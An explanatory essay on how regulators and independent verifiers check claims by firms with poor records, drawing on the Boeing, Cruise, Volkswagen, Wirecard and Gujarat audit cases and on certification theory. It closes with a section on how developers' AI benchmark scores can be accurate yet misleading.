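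The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found 33 product registrations that apparently relied on identical test reports from one Chinese laboratory, some of them for different products. The laboratory has admitted submitting copied data, and the FCC is moving to withdraw its recognition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026). The FCC also refuses to recognise any laboratory under the control of a "foreign adversary" country, whatever its record, and has excluded 23 laboratories under that rule. The government may have security reasons for the rule, but an honest laboratory in such a country gains nothing with the FCC by staying honest. Tirole identified the same problem in groups with a bad reputation.

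Eurofins, which has more than 950 laboratories in 57 countries, admitted that some analysts at a Pennsylvania site had recorded test results selectively. The FDA sent it a warning letter and called its response inadequate, according to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins' selective recording that 'compromises' data*. The agency's first public step against Mid-Link was also a warning letter. The FDA had no device application to reject in the Eurofins case, because the tests were mostly routine checks on drugs and ingredients under different rules. The comparison does not show that the FDA treats large Western laboratories more gently, though it would look more like a double standard if Eurofins failed to correct the problem and the agency did nothing further.

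### Boeing and the authority to certify its own aircraft

The FAA relies on Boeing to make some of its decisions as well as to supply data. Under a programme that began in 2009, the FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to act on its behalf. Their tasks included issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate.

Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for pilot training requirements by concealing that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA had understood. As a result, the pilot manuals did not mention the software. The FAA staff learned about the lower speeds only after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Another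 crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty.

In November 2019 the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults such as gaps between fuselage sections. The agency said this would let it confirm that Boeing's corrective measures were working (Michigan Public, 2022). Boeing kept its other delegated tasks and continued building aircraft.

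This remedy did not closely match the deception, because an inspector who checks that a finished aircraft conforms to its approved design will not discover that Boeing concealed something about the design. The approval of a new version, the MAX-7, in August 2026 was more relevant to the original problem. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas.

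For years the FAA also had no rule for when to return the authority. FAA officials tried to return it in August 2023. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an account of the inspector general's findings on the travel blog View from the Wing, the officials had no objective criteria, problems with 737 inspections were increasing, and the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, which ended the attempt. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA still had not established criteria.

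The agency's next attempt was better designed. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months in which findings about production quality were similar in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, the FAA (2026) returned to Boeing the authority to issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026.

The alternating weeks let the FAA directly compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors. If Boeing's inspectors had been overlooking faults to speed up deliveries, the findings should have differed. But the FAA's announcement contains no figures, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the agency was comparing them. The trial is therefore better evidence of how Boeing's inspectors work under close observation than of how they will work without it. The FAA says it will continue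 its audits, but the inspector general had found that FAA inspectors rarely made unscheduled visits or checked work outside the weekday first shift.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

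Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video at the meeting.

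Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it to regulators instead of describing it. Poor internet connections had hampered the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. The claim that Cruise intended to mislead the DMV therefore remains an allegation. However, Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

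| Agency | What it acted on | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresentation about their safety | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | An incomplete account of the crash | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash reports that omitted the dragging | $1.5 million and extra reporting |
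| US Department of Justice | A false report to federal investigators | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial next to the roughly $2 billion a year GM was spending on Cruise. Losing the permits was much worse, because Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in its most important market. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later resumed testing in other states with people behind the wheel.

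Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and cost of expanding the business. The suspension had contributed to both problems by keeping Cruise's cars off the road while its rival Waymo expanded. But Cruise was losing so much money that it might have closed even if its staff had described the crash fully on the first day.

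### Does watching past offenders more closely work?

In each of these cases, the regulator treated a firm more strictly because of its record. The economist Winston Harrington explained why this can work in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). He began with a puzzle in American pollution control, where most firms seemed to obey the rules most of the time even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare.

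Suppose it costs Tarnwell $10,000 a year to clean its factory's waste water, and the maximum fine for not doing so is $15,000. If each factory has a 17% chance of inspection each year, Tarnwell can expect to pay about $2,600 a year in fines, so it will not clean the water.

Now suppose the regulator divides factories into an ordinary list and a watch list. It inspects 10% of those on the ordinary list each year and does not fine violators, but moves them to the watch list. There it inspects 60% a year and fines every violator $15,000. A factory on the watch list that passes an inspection returns to the ordinary list. Tarnwell has three reasonable strategies:

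| Strategy | Average cost per year in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always clean the water | $10,000 |
| Never clean it, and stay on the watch list | $9,000 |
| Clean it only while on the watch list | $1,400 |

Tarnwell will choose the cheapest option and clean its water in about one year in seven. That is a small improvement, but the regulator still has only a 17% chance of inspecting the average factory each year. Nobody pays a fine, because Tarnwell violates the rules only when violations carry no fine. On the watch list, fines would cost it $9,000 a year and cleaning costs $10,000, so the threat of fines alone would not be enough to make it clean. Tarnwell cleans the water because doing so gets it off the list.

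The regulator can increase compliance by making release from suspicion harder. If it releases only a third of the factories that pass an inspection, Tarnwell will clean its water in one year out of three, though the regulator will have to do more inspections. But if release becomes nearly impossible, Tarnwell will stop cleaning and pay the fines. An agency loses this influence if it keeps a firm under suspicion permanently or has no criteria for ending the suspicion.

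In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer tested how much such a system achieves. The US Environmental Protection Agency classifies the worst air polluters as high priority violators and punishes them more severely. The economists used plants' decisions about when to invest in pollution controls to estimate how costly plants found the investment, the fines and the classification itself. In their simulation, making enforcement independent of a plant's history while holding total fines constant raised the damage from pollution by 164%.

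This effect is large, but it comes from a simulation and depends on plants responding to the new rules as modeled. It also concerns pollution violations, which are easier to detect than false statements to a regulator, and a firm on a watch list may respond by getting better at hiding things.

### Does harsh treatment teach firms to hide problems?

Suppose Tarnwell discovers a fault in its filter that the regulator has a 10% chance of finding. The penalty is $200,000 if Tarnwell reports the fault and $1 million if it stays silent and the regulator finds out. Staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000, so Tarnwell will say nothing. Doubling both penalties would not change its decision.

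The regulator could get Tarnwell to report the fault by widening the gap between the two penalties. Tarnwell would report if doing so cost less than $100,000, or if the penalty for concealment were more than $2 million. The FAA takes the first approach. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA waives civil penalties for manufacturers that promptly disclose a violation, stop it and develop a comprehensive fix. The violation must have been inadvertent, so a firm cannot break a rule deliberately and then confess to avoid the fine. The drawback is that a firm expecting forgiveness has less reason to prevent mistakes.

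The federal penalties against Cruise also fit this approach, since they were for reports that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If Cruise had reported this immediately, it might still have lost its permits on safety grounds, but it would not have been penalized for false reporting.

The objection is stronger against the Application Integrity Policy. Because the FDA counts repeated careless errors as wrongful acts, a firm that finds such errors in several applications may fear that reporting them will halt the review of all its applications. The agency considers a firm's cooperation, but mainly as a condition of release from the policy. Firms would have more reason to report their own errors if the FDA clearly promised milder treatment for doing so.

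Staff at Ranbaxy's Toansa factory were hiding failed tests five years after the FDA had acted against the company's Paonta Sahib factory. Severe treatment may have led them to conceal bad results, or they may have been continuing an old habit that sanctions had not stopped. A few exposed cases cannot show how often either explanation holds, because successful concealment goes unrecorded.

### Can a regulator shut out a firm it needs?

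California could suspend Cruise easily because hardly anyone depended on its taxis. Airlines could not quickly replace Boeing's aircraft, and some medicines have only one or two suppliers. A firm that knows it is hard to replace has less to fear from exclusion, as the share prices of the largest American defence contractors suggested.

The FDA's treatment of banned drug factories supports the objection. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the agency has exempted products made at more than 20 foreign factories from its own import bans since 2013. The exemptions let in more than 150 drugs or their ingredients, including antibiotics and chemotherapy treatments. At one Sun Pharma factory, returning inspectors found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. The agency kept both the ban and the exemptions. Thakur, who had reported Ranbaxy, asked ProPublica whether it would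 trust "somebody who repeatedly lies to you".

The FDA argues that the exemptions prevented shortages of essential drugs. Patients who go without chemotherapy may well be worse off than those who take a drug from a suspect factory, so the agency was right to consider more than the manufacturer's record. It told ProPublica that it had required extra testing of these drugs before shipment, with outside consultants to verify the results. In principle, such testing answers the objection, because a regulator that cannot exclude a firm can still refuse to take its word. The FAA did this when it let Boeing keep building aircraft but signed the certificates itself.

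The FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs after they went on sale or actively track whether they had harmed anyone. It therefore relied on checks that the manufacturers arranged at factories it had banned. It also left doctors and patients largely unaware of the exemptions, so they could not look for alternatives. The agency first mentioned the exemptions to Congress in 2024, in a footnote, although a 2012 law had required it to describe how it was dealing with shortages.

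In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more prescription drugs itself (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). It will buy the drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers, so manufacturers cannot choose which samples it gets. The agency has not said how many drugs it will test, how often, or what it will do about failures beyond publishing them.

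## When an independent check can replace trust in the firm

Suppose Tarnwell has misled buyers so often that its claims no longer tell them anything about whether a filter works. When it claims that a new filter removes 99% of the lead, buyers can rely only on the base rate, which is that 60% of such filters work. An outside laboratory then tests the filter with a method that passes 95% of the filters that work and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such filters, 600 work and 570 of them pass, while 400 don't work and 40 of them pass. If Tarnwell's filter passes, the probability that the claim is true is 570/610, or about 93%. This is slightly higher than the 91% that buyers gave Tarnwell's untested claim in the earlier example, where they were 90% sure that the firm was honest, so a decent test can give buyers at least as much confidence in a known opportunist's filter as a good reputation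 would.

Suppose Tarnwell works out how to get 60% of its bad filters through the test. Then 240 bad filters pass along with 570 good ones, so a pass raises the probability that a filter is good to only 570/810, or about 70%.

The 10% and the 60% are false-pass rates, the share of false claims that a check approves. If the rate depends on whether Tarnwell cheats, buyers have to judge how honest Tarnwell is before they can interpret the certificate. The table repeats the calculation for firms with different records, assuming that honest firms never game the test.

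| Probability that the firm is honest | Belief with no check | Belief after a pass, if nobody can game the check | Belief after a pass, if opportunists can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (clean record) | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| 31% (one exposed false claim) | 68% | 95% | 77% |
| 0% (known opportunist) | 60% | 93% | 70% |

An independent check can replace trust in a firm only to the extent that the check's false-pass rate does not depend on the firm's honesty. Without a check, a clean record raises belief in the firm's claim by 31 percentage points. That effect falls to about 6 points with a check that nobody can game, but stays above 25 with the gameable one.

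Failing filters that work matters much less to buyers than passing filters that don't. If the laboratory passed only 80% of working filters instead of 95%, a pass would still raise buyers' confidence in the known opportunist's claim to 92%. Strict tests therefore hurt honest manufacturers, whose working filters fail more often, but only slightly reduce the value of a pass.

### How a false claim gets through

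A dishonest firm has chances to raise the false-pass rate at every stage, from wording the claim to publishing the result. To close them off, a check has to meet seven conditions:

- The claim is precise enough to be false.
- The thing tested is the thing sold.
- The firm cannot recognise or shape the test.
- The verifier has enough access to find out the truth.
- The verifier does not depend on the firm.
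- Someone publishes the result, whatever it is.
- Someone repeats the check when the product changes.

Epic's accuracy claim for its sepsis model was too loose for an independent test to check. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so both sets of accuracy figures could have been right. If Epic had specified the definition, the patients and the alert threshold beforehand, the Michigan test could have shown whether the claim was true.

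The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had European approval for breast implants containing a medical-grade silicone gel. It filled many of them with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. PIP's German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company's quality system on visits announced in advance and did not test implants from the market. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff had hidden the evidence before these visits. French inspectors discovered the cheaper gel in 2010, and a court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013. A verifier that bought implants from hospitals and analysed the gel would not have needed PIP's cooperation.

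### Volkswagen's defeat device

Before a carmaker can sell a car in the United States, it must show that the car stays within limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. These fixed conditions make results comparable between cars but also make the test easy to recognise.

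Volkswagen's defeat device, as regulators call such software, monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation. The laboratory's false-pass rate for these cars was close to 100%, and repeating the test would not have lowered it.

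Researchers who had not set out to catch Volkswagen made the measurements that exposed the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, expected American diesel cars to be cleaner than European ones and asked West Virginia University to measure some on the road with portable equipment. The university reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit on the rollers. A BMW had mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

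That comparison did not establish the cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. The European Union has used road tests as well as laboratory tests since 2017.

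A firm can also tailor its product to a test without detecting when the test happens. In China, buyers of milk estimated its protein content from its nitrogen, so some suppliers watered the milk down and added melamine, a toxic chemical rich in nitrogen. Contaminated baby formula put thousands of infants in hospital in 2008. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, review checks in several industries and note that food safety relies on tests at several stages, run by people with different methods and incentives.

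The value of a second test depends on whether it shares the first test's weaknesses. If Tarnwell's filter passes two tests, each with a 10% false-pass rate and unrelated weaknesses, the second pass raises confidence in the claim from 93% to over 99%. If the trick that beats the first test also beats the second, the second pass doesn't raise confidence at all.

### Missing access, missing results and old certificates

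Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia. EY, its auditor, approved its accounts for years. In 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether the money was there. Wirecard conceded that June that the money probably did not exist. EY needed evidence that Wirecard could not control. The proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits of AI companies largely on whether they use evidence the company cannot control.

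A sound test is also much less informative if the firm can choose which results to publish. Suppose Tarnwell sends a bad filter to six laboratories, each with a 10% false-pass rate and unrelated errors. The chance that at least one passes it is about 47% (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>). Buyers who knew that Tarnwell used six laboratories and chose which results to publish would put the probability that a claim backed by one published pass is true at only 76%.

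In 2008 Turner and colleagues checked medical journals for the results of 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the FDA. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result. About half the trials had succeeded, but someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% had. Comparing the journals with the FDA's register revealed this gap, which is a good argument for requiring firms to register tests before running them.

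Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate is a bad sign only when sellers are responsible for seeking certification. If it is up to buyers to order the check, a missing certificate means only that no buyer has ordered one.

Finally, a certificate can become outdated. When FAA staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX's pilot manuals, they relied on Boeing's original design, in which the software operated only at high speed. Their decision stayed in force after Boeing changed the design. A certificate should therefore name the version tested and lapse after a significant change. Since a firm may prefer not to report such a change, the verifier should also periodically test products already on sale.

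### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying verifiers comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, industrial plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The system had several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, because plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a full audit of a textile plant,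 the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The changes were:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
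- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

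At plants that paid their own auditors, 93% of the audit readings for particles from boilers were within the legal limit, but 41% of the back-check readings were. Nearly three quarters of the audit readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it is within the limit but not suspiciously low.

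These are the approximate results across all pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the study's estimates, on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Plant pays its own auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
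| False-pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

These figures are close to the 70% and 93% in the Tarnwell example. The reform made a pass much better evidence, though it did not eliminate false reports.

The reform also changed how the same auditors behaved. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants than at plants under the old system. The improvement therefore can't be due to more honest auditors joining the scheme.

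Once the reports became more accurate, plants had more reason to clean up. Duflo and colleagues surveyed them about six months after the last audits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator, even if their reports were honest. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers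 cap extreme values.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and even with back-checks, a lenient auditor would be more likely to be hired again without random assignment. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

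India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the Gujarat researchers are right about how the parts of an audit system work together, the rules' effectiveness will also depend heavily on who pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats their measurements.

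### Dependence in other industries

A verifier can depend on the firm it checks for a job or other business, as well as for its fee. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit would have put both fees at risk, and Andersen sometimes audited work it had helped design.

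Rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, have a similar problem because the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, they gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted. Honest error could explain some of this, because few people expected American house prices to fall so far.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that the agencies' business interests also mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that assessed the same bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the grades that a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The grades differed more when the borrower-paid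 agency probably had more business at stake.

Both studies infer the bias. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims that it had inflated ratings. It acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating model but did not admit breaking the law, so the fraud remains an allegation.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that they would receive an upfront fee for reviewing a security, even if the issuer then chose another agency to rate it. An agency would therefore lose less money by giving an issuer bad news, but the issuer still decided which agency would get its next deal. Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign the agencies, which is closer to what the researchers did in Gujarat, but Congress ordered a study instead.

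Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by regulators, large customers and levies on a whole industry as other possible sources of payment. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer can also protect itself by excluding the risk from its policy. There is little evidence yet on how well any of these alternatives work.

### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

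An honest certifier may still have reasons to tell buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

Suppose 100 manufacturers each sell one filter. The filters' values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and they cost nothing to make. Only the manufacturer knows what its filter is worth, but a single laboratory can measure this perfectly. If the laboratory publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging a flat fee of $25. Manufacturers with filters worth more than $50 will pay it, and the others will sell theirs untested for $25, the average value of an untested filter. The laboratory earns $1,250.

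Now suppose the laboratory charges just under $50 to certify only that a filter is not worthless. If buyers assume that an uncertified filter is worth nothing, every manufacturer whose filter has any value will pay. Buyers then value a certified filter at the average, $50. The laboratory earns almost $5,000, though its certificates give buyers very little information about how much each filter is worth.

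Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In Gujarat, however, dozens of audit firms competed and produced unreliable reports, probably because a plant could shop around for a false reading that nobody would check, whereas certifiers in the theory report truthfully under the rules they announce. Competition can therefore make certificates worse when certifiers compete to please the firm rather than to be believed.

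A certifier whose fee rises with the grade has an incentive to inflate grades, so regulators have favoured flat fees. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, find that buyers can learn less under flat fees. A laboratory that could charge each manufacturer according to its result could publish exact scores and still earn the maximum profit. With a flat fee, it has to group good and bad filters together to earn as much. This does not harm trade in their model, but the model leaves out grade inflation, the problem that flat fees are meant to solve. The result is therefore a weak argument against flat fees and a better one for also setting rules on what certifiers must publish.

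Unlike the manufacturer in the filter example, a firm often doesn't know whether its claim is true, because nobody has run the relevant test. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) study a monopoly certifier that can both get sellers to reveal what they know and produce new test data. It can get sellers to reveal what they know by offering a menu of certificates at different prices, because a seller's choice shows how confident it is. The certifier reveals all of this private information but holds back new test data, even though producing the data costs it nothing.

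The reason is that a more informative test for weak sellers would also attract strong ones, who are more likely to do well on it. The certifier would then have to leave strong sellers more of the profit to stop them from choosing that test. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to produce more new information. For Tarnwell, this would mean requiring a test in hard water if no one had run one.

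Even an imperfect certifier can be much better than none. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose how good to make their products. It finds that a certifier gives them a reason to improve quality, though not to the level they would choose if buyers were fully informed. Some vagueness may also help keep a certifier honest. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, and shows that noisy results can make honest certification more attractive to high-quality producers, who then invest more than they would under full disclosure.

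### When checking every claim costs too much

A verifier does not have to check every claim. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an investor who can learn what a business earned only by paying for an inspection. If the investor must decide in advance which reports to inspect, the best contract resembles a loan. The business pays a fixed sum, and the investor inspects only if the business says it cannot pay. A business that pays in full has nothing to gain by exaggerating its earnings, so the investor need not inspect it. Similarly, nobody needs to test a Tarnwell filter that the company admits has failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 342 admitted failure, so a verifier that tested only claims of success would run about a third fewer tests.

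Townsend also noted that inspecting at random could be cheaper still. Suppose Tarnwell sells 100 batches of filters a year and a test costs $3,000 per batch, or $300,000 for all of them. Tarnwell gains $50,000 by selling a bad batch as good. If a test exposes the batch, Tarnwell loses that gain and pays a $1 million fine, but the test misses 10% of bad batches. If the verifier tests six of the 100 batches at random, a bad batch has a 5.4% chance of exposure, so the expected cost of lying about it is $56,700. That is more than the $50,000 gain, and the six tests cost only $18,000.

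The share of batches the verifier has to test depends on the fine and on the false-pass rate:

| | False-pass rate of 10% | False-pass rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | 6% | 12% |
| Fine of $100,000 | 38% | 84% |

Without a fine, even testing every batch would not deter Tarnwell, because a false claim would cost it nothing and succeed one time in ten. Large fines allow a verifier to test far fewer batches, but only if the firm can pay them.

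Mookherjee and Png (1989) later extended this argument in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, finding that the best schemes generally use random audits and reward people whose reports prove true. Without such a reward, an honest firm chosen for an audit bears the inconvenience without compensation.

Random audits are hard to sustain when they work. If the threat of an audit keeps every firm honest, the verifier finds no violations, and someone will propose cutting its budget. Firms that expect the cut have less to fear. The verifier therefore needs to commit publicly to a rate of testing while keeping each visit a surprise, as the Gujarat researchers did with their back-checks.

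Such audits also do little about honest errors. A fine may persuade Tarnwell to check its meters more often, but it cannot deter a mistake that nobody knows about. If one bad batch could kill people, it makes sense to test every batch. The EU combines the two approaches. Manufacturers can declare that most products meet its safety rules, but they must keep the technical evidence, and authorities make spot checks. For high-risk products, an outside body must first review and test the design. PIP's implants were in that category, which shows that requiring a check for every product is not enough if the check is weak.

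### What no check can settle

Measurements don't show what a firm knew or intended, so regulators learned that Volkswagen had built software to hide its cars' pollution only when the company admitted it. A verifier with access to emails and staff can sometimes find out what a firm knew or planned, but can't be sure what the firm will intend later, because its managers or incentives may change.

The verifier also cannot confirm forecasts, since no laboratory can test a cartridge that Tarnwell has not built yet. It can check whether Tarnwell's engineers have evidence that the cartridge will last twelve months, and it can keep a record of the company's forecasts and their outcomes. Both help buyers judge the next forecast, but buyers still have to decide how far to believe it.

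The hardest problem is a fact that the firm has not disclosed and nobody else has thought to ask about. If Tarnwell knows that the plastic in its filter releases a toxic substance other than lead, the filter will still pass a perfect test for lead. Financial auditors have far more access than a laboratory that tests a single product, yet Brundage and colleagues describe auditors' record at detecting deliberate fraud as weak. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", while the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud.

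A verifier is more likely to find problems if it searches for them instead of only checking the firm's claims. Companies pay security experts to attack their computer systems, and the experts often find weaknesses that the companies' own staff missed. But if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Often the only people who know what to look for are the firm's employees or people who have recently left, like Dinesh Thakur of Ranbaxy.

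## Checking claims about what AI models can do

AI developers usually announce a new model with a list of benchmark scores. These scores are among the easiest technical claims to check, because outsiders can run many of the same tests once the model is on sale. But repeating a test only shows whether a score is accurate, not whether it is misleading.

### How a true score can mislead

GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Experts wrote them to be hard for non-experts even with a search engine. A program sends each question to the model, picks out the letter the model chose and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Since each question has four options, guessing would earn about 25%. The software and settings around the model during the test, called the harness,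 determine what instructions the model gets, how long it can work and what tools it can use.

A developer can report such a score accurately and still give a false picture. It can run forty tests and announce only the ten on which it beats its rivals, much as Tarnwell printed only its soft-water result. It can also give the model several attempts at each problem and count any success. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time will solve it at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>). The higher figure is useful to a programmer who can run all five answers and keep the one that works, but not to someone who can't tell which answer is right.

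The harness matters because a model may do much better in one that lets it keep notes or run code. Training data matters because benchmark questions spread across the internet, where developers collect text to train their models. If a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of the whole set, it will score 72%, even if nobody at the company meant it to learn those answers. The company may also have tested a different version of the model from the one it sells.

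Repeating the test on the released model exposes some of these problems and misses others:

| Source of a misleading score | Does repeating the test reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Favourable choice of tests | No |
| Several attempts per question | Yes, if the verifier allows only one |
| Favourable harness | Yes, if the verifier uses a different one |
| Training on the questions | No, because the verifier gets the inflated score too |
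| A different version of the model | Yes, but only after release |

### Eight developers on one test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own results. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
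| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

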